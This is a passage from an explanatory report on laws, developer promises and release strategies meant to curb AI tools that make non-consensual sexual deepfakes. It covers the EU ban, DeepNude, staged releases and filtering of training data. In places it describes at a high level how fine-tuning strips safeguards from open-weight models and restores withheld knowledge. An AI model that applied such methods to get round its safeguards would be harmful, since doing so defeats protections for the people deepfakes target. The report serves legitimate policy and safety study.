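The best reply is that the network still needed businesses the EU can reach. Its users found it through ads on Meta's platforms, then installed its apps and paid through Apple's and Google's app stores. If those companies refuse to deal with the network, it loses most of its new European users, wherever its servers are. This argument is weaker for a website with regular visitors, and it doesn't apply to a model people have already downloaded.

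Foreign law can also change what an operator does before anyone enforces it. MrDeepFakes blocked visitors from the United Kingdom in April 2024, after the British government proposed to outlaw making sexual deepfakes without consent. The proposal was not yet law, and the site's owner was apparently in Canada.

A separate objection was that the ban was unnecessary. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* reports that the Commission initially thought existing legislation, especially the Digital Services Act, was enough to secure some compliance. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms. His approach fills a gap, because the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and app during the surge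 in January. But on the first day of the ban, the Commission still needed the Digital Services Act to question the companies that bring the tools to users.

### Britain and the United States

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw making and distributing nudify tools. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images, said the tools had "no reason to exist as a product", according to Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*. Parliament passed the offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but in June Transformer described it as pending implementation. Prosecutors therefore probably could not yet use it against people who supplied the tools, though British law already covered people who made such images.

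The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images published without consent but, as CBS News points out, does not target the tools that make them. President Trump signed it in May 2025. It makes knowingly publishing such images a crime, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal process.

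California law goes further and penalises people who knowingly help to create non-consensual deepfake pornography. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used this law to demand that Apple and Google remove 13 apps and stop processing payments for their developers. The companies could face penalties of at least $25,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*. Google removed all five apps on its list. Apple removed three of its eight and told four other developers to fix their apps or lose their listings.

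Suing the operators has had less certain results. San Francisco sued 16 nudify websites in 2024. *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* reports that a former employee of one of them later told Der Spiegel that its operators seemed "unimpressed by the lawsuit" and had bought a network of similar services. This is one person's account, but Der Spiegel also found evidence that the service owned at least ten others. Apple and Google responded within weeks to letters about apps that earned them only a small part of their income, whereas the website's operators would have had to give up their whole business.

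Courts can also punish individual users. In September 2025, an Australian court ordered Antonio Rotondo, a prolific former user of MrDeepFakes, to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of Australian women. Such cases may deter others, but they are slow and require identifying the person responsible.

Laws that rely on notices and complaints leave much of this work to victims. A woman can't ask a platform to remove an image she has never seen, and the 48-hour deadline starts only when she reports it. When the EU ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, similarly said that removing content after the harm is far from enough. A ban on tools lets regulators act against an app because of what it does, without waiting for a victim to come forward. But for this to work, regulators have to test apps themselves, because an authority that waits for complaints will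 miss the same private images that platforms miss.

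## Can a developer's promise to stop be believed?

Most developers who withdraw a tool do so before a court or regulator forces them to, so the public has little more than their word that it will stay withdrawn. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise is credible only if breaking it would be impossible or would harm the person who made it. Sincerity is not enough, because the temptation to break the promise comes later.

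Schelling's example is a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet, but both know that nothing will enforce the promise once the victim is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper a shameful secret that the kidnapper could reveal. The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because the victim has something to lose by talking.

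The same idea gives a rough test for developers. A self-interested developer keeps a promise if

q × L > G

where G is what the developer would gain by breaking it, L is what it would lose if somebody caught it and made it pay, and q is the chance of that happening. If the gain is $30,000 and the chance is 10%, the loss has to exceed $300,000. Some people also keep promises out of conscience, but outsiders can't tell in advance who they are.

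### What developers promise

A promise to stop selling a tool is the easiest to keep because it depends only on the developer, and outsiders can check whether the website still takes orders. But the promise covers very little, since the developer could honour it while giving the tool away, licensing it to a partner or selling the whole business.

Once other people have copies of a tool, its developer cannot keep a promise that no one will be able to get it. Microsoft set itself a similar condition when it withdrew VibeVoice, then later removed that condition from the notice. The promise is reasonable for a hosted tool whose weights never left the server, as long as the developer also rules out selling or publishing them.

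A developer that promises "We will quit if it is misused" still decides what counts as misuse, how much is too much, and whether to look for it. By the time misuse is obvious, the tool may have many paying customers, so the developer has the most to gain from breaking the promise when it is supposed to act on it. A firmer promise would set a limit, such as closing the service if more than one in 1,000 requests tries to undress a real person, and let an outside auditor check a sample of requests. The developer could also let an independent body run the server that must approve the program each time it starts. Few companies would agree to that, because it gives somebody else the power to end their business.

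### DeepNude's promise against its sale

In his closing statement, quoted by NDTV, DeepNude's maker wrote, "We don't want to make money this way," which expressed a wish but committed him to nothing. The statement ended by saying that the world was "not yet ready" for DeepNude, which left room for a comeback. Sophos, a security company, noted that he put the program up for sale three weeks later.

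His firmer promise was to release no further versions. He may have technically kept it, since any new version would have come from the buyer. The promise was also weak by Schelling's standard, because he could gain $30,000, nobody knew his name, and no one could legally hold him to a Twitter post. He had already told Motherboard about his money problems, so the temptation was foreseeable.

He could have made the promise stronger in several ways:

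- He could have destroyed the model, the code and the training photos. He would then have had much less to sell, although a buyer could still have found a copy on a file-sharing network.
- He could have transferred the rights to an organisation with a reason to enforce them, such as the campaign group CCRI. He could no longer have sold the program lawfully, and the new owner could have sent copyright notices against exact copies. The notices would probably not have covered versions that other programmers wrote from scratch.
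- He could have given his name and signed an agreement with a penalty for breaking it. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because nobody would do business with a company that could break every contract for free.

A settlement in San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify websites permanently bars an operator called Briver from running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office. If Briver breaks the settlement, the city can return to court against a defendant it has already identified. This makes Briver's commitment more credible than an apology, but the settlement does not bind anyone else. The office also reports that ten websites are offline or no longer accessible in California, though a site that blocks only Californians can still serve everybody else.

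### Why outsiders can hardly check a deletion

A developer can't run a test to prove that it has no copies of a model left. It could let an auditor watch it wipe one disk while it keeps a copy on another. Even an honest developer may be wrong, because copies can survive in old backups or on a former employee's laptop. A developer that keeps the training data and remembers the method can also train a similar model again.

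Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, shows that a certificate of deletion may be unreliable. After learning in 2015 that data on its users had reached the firm, Facebook obtained certifications that the people holding the data had destroyed it. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed.

Regulators can increase the penalties for lying about deletion. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' photos and to confirm this under penalty of perjury. The regulator still can't check whether every copy is gone, but the company and whoever signs the statement risk much more if one turns up.

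### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Alberto, DeepNude's maker, gave Vice a different defence for building the tool. He said that the technology was already "within everyone's reach", so DeepNude "doesn't change much" for people with bad intentions, and that someone else would build such a tool within a year. This is hard to reconcile with his reason for closing the app the next day, which was concern about 500,000 people using it.

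Even if he was right about the year, a year's delay would matter. People publicly shared about 105,000 of the Telegram bot's images in its first year or so. If a comparable tool had arrived a year later and people had used it at the same rate, they would have shared about 105,000 fewer images by any later date.

The argument is most convincing when the method is public, the materials are cheap and several teams are already working on the same thing. It fails if later developers depend on the first release, as the bot's operator probably did. It also fails if other capable developers hold back too. Suppose ten developers could build a tool, and each has a 10% chance of releasing it in a given year. If one of them decides not to, the chance that at least one of the other nine goes ahead is

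1 − 0.9^9 = 61%

Another developer will then probably release the tool, but there is still a 39% chance that one developer's decision to withhold it keeps it off the market for a year. If all ten developers release it because they expect someone else to, they make their own prediction come true.

The early image generators show both sides of the argument. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted tool with filters on requests and images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports no evidence that anyone succeeded in using it at scale to make fake nudes of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, and its variants became the main tools for making such images. OpenAI's caution kept its own model from contributing much to the abuse, but OpenAI couldn't control Stability AI, which could also have chosen not to publish its weights.

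The argument that a replacement would soon appear anyway gives a developer little reason to keep selling a tool. If it is right, withdrawal prevents little harm, but honest users also lose little because they can switch. The developer still has to decide whether to make money from the harm, which Alberto said he didn't want to do.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open-weight model adds to what people could already do with hosted models or older technology. An assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse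 against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues judge the marginal risk of fake nudes from recent open image models to be considerable. People could already make them with Photoshop, face-swapping programs and a Telegram bot, but the new models can also be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small set of examples, to produce sexual images of a specific person. Once someone shares a fine-tuned model, people without expertise can use it.

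They think it is generally not feasible to keep general-purpose image models from spreading, since many run on a laptop or phone. But they think crackdowns on models tailored to making fake nudes are feasible and justified.

Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection was low. AI models have become much better at this since, so a developer should test its own model before relying on that judgement. Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in 2026 when it objected to the suspension of Fable 5, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

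A weakness of the method is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable alone. If ten releases each raise the risk by 7%, the total nearly doubles. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

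### Keeping the ability to stop

A promise to withdraw a tool is easier to believe if the developer hosts it first and learns how people use it before publishing any weights.

A developer can also release a tool in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version over fears of fake news and spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own full-size copy in August. OpenAI and other researchers used the delay to study misuse and ways to detect the model's text. Because GPT-2 caused so little visible harm, it is hard to say whether the delay prevented any.

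Z.AI staged the 2026 release of its model GLM-5.3 by audience instead of by model size. Tse and colleagues report that the company, citing dual-use risks, first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then gave broader access through its servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this release as a good example, so an outside assessment would be more persuasive.

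A developer can also keep an essential part of the tool on its own server, as Microsoft did by withholding the component that creates new voices for VibeVoice-Realtime. Tse and colleagues describe research on training a model with certain abilities in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the public release. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. Withholding a part is most useful if that part is hard to rebuild.

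Identity checks are strong on a hosted tool, where the server can refuse a user at any time, but much weaker for downloads, because one approved user can pass the file to everybody else, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A developer could trace leaks by putting a different hidden mark in each approved user's copy. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat hidden marks in weights with some effort, but the marks would still raise the chance of catching a leaker, which makes an approved user's promise not to share the file more credible.

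### Release zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. They advise full release in the green zone, where risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that other people have modified. In the yellow zone, a developer should restrict access or open it in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend release until it has reassessed the model.

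They recommend judging a model by what a skilled team could make it do after removing its safeguards. They also think an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer can't monitor its use or cut off users. If such a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, the developer can only ask hosts and others to help limit the damage.

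This is sensible advice but a fairly weak promise. The framework calls for an overall judgement of the model's abilities, likely misusers, setting and society's defences, with no single numerical limit for each zone. A company that wants to release a model can therefore usually argue that it belongs in a lower zone, and outsiders may struggle to show that the company is wrong. The framework would bind companies more if they published their test results and let somebody else choose the zone.

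### Leaving harmful material out of the training data

If a model never learns something harmful, its developer has less to disable later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons without losing other abilities.

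Researchers built a filter that searched the training documents for a list of technical terms. The stricter version discarded every document containing at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small AI model at a later stage of training to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on the unfiltered text. They asked all the models questions about biology that is related to weapons research but relatively harmless.

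The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, though still much worse than the comparison model. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

The team next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models that had only received safeguards after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also wore away the safeguards added after training, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

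The results are good evidence that the effects of filtering training data last longer than safeguards added afterwards, but they come from small models that performed worse than others of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer, and that none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. They concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be collecting the right text, since the datasets and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make.

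Filtering probably protects less against fake nudes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but it seems not to work for general tendencies such as being offensive. Nude pictures are also much easier to collect than expert texts on dangerous biology. A filter would still stop a casual user who wants a model that works immediately.

### How release choices shaped misuse

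The versions of Stable Diffusion provide a rough natural experiment in filtering training data. Stability AI trained the first version on loosely filtered web images, some of them sexual, and published the weights in August 2022. The licence, beta testing and removable image filter did little to prevent abuse. In November it released version 2.0, trained on data from which it had filtered adult content. Users complained that this version was bad at nudity, and Stability AI appears to have resumed training on adult images for the next major version, SDXL, released in July 2023.

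*Video Deepfake Abuse* compares how people used the three on Civitai:

| Version | Search results for explicit images | Variants tagged as explicit | Explicit variants per ordinary variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | at least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall to 128 overstates the filter's effect, because people also made far fewer ordinary variants of 2.x. The ratios imply about 930, compared with about 76,000 for 1.x. The share of explicit variants also fell, but much less than the raw count. The filter and other changes both contributed to 2.x's unpopularity, and users also complained that 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles.

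Anyone who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 could keep using the first version, so filtering the training data probably moved people between models more than it reduced the number of fake nudes. If Stability AI had filtered the data for the first version, users would have had no older model to fall back on. The company's return to unfiltered training also shows that filtering the data for one model doesn't commit a developer to doing so for the next.

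The same pattern may be repeating with video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* studies ten popular families of open-weight video models. Two of these families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the search results that mentioned any of the ten on three Reddit forums for explicit AI content, compared with 40% on three general forums. On Civitai, Wan produced 94% of the explicit videos but also 91% of the ordinary ones, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. The counts cover all explicit content, including videos of invented people, so they measure abuse only indirectly.

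None of the ten developers reported a staged release or a test of what their model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Alibaba mentioned filtering sexual material in a single sentence of its technical report. When the study's researchers asked all ten for details, only one replied. The developers may have done more than they disclosed, but nobody can hold them to precautions they have not described. US states have begun to create legal risks for developers who take no precautions. An Arkansas law from April 2025 lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards.

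Some developers may think safeguards are pointless now that unsafe models are public. *Video Deepfake Abuse* calls this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and compares the situation with online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone who looks hard enough, but research cited in the study found that removing links to them from search results raises legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison supports making unsafe models harder to get, although unlike film fans, somebody who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative.

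### What honest users lose

The main arguments for publishing weights apply to ordinary general-purpose models and hardly at all to tools like DeepNude. Kapoor and colleagues argue that publishing weights lets more people decide what a model may do, whereas the developer of a hosted model decides alone. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, and small firms can build products without paying to train a model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 family of models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices for rented computing, which is too much for most small firms.

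They also warn against depending on one model. If thousands of products use the same one, a flaw in it affects them all, just as security holes in widely used processors left a large share of the world's computers vulnerable in 2018. Openness doesn't solve every problem, since many researchers also need the training data, and a handful of companies still supply most of the chips.

Withdrawal takes away many of these benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, which prevents scientists from repeating earlier experiments on the same model. Fable 5's customers lost access for 18 days because of a dispute that didn't involve most of them. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model doesn't face this risk. Publishing the weights is therefore a credible promise in Schelling's sense, both to honest users and to people who plan to misuse the model, because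 the developer can't take the model back even if it later wants to.

Developers should weigh the loss to legitimate users before withdrawing a tool. If 10,000 people use a speech tool to make audiobooks and 20 use it to commit fraud, and nearly all the fraudsters would switch to another tool, withdrawing it may do more harm than good.

### How notice periods invite archiving

Civitai's notice period gave its users time to archive the add-ons. Notice is safer for a hosted tool, because customers can save their work but can't download the weights. A developer of a downloadable tool can stop new downloads without warning and give existing users notice before ending updates or licence checks. Those users already have the program, so the notice gives them nothing new to copy, though it may prompt some of them to share the program. Researchers who later need a withdrawn model would have to ask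 the developer for it.

If a developer credibly promises before release to withdraw a model as soon as people misuse it, anyone who might want the model later has a reason to download it on the first day.
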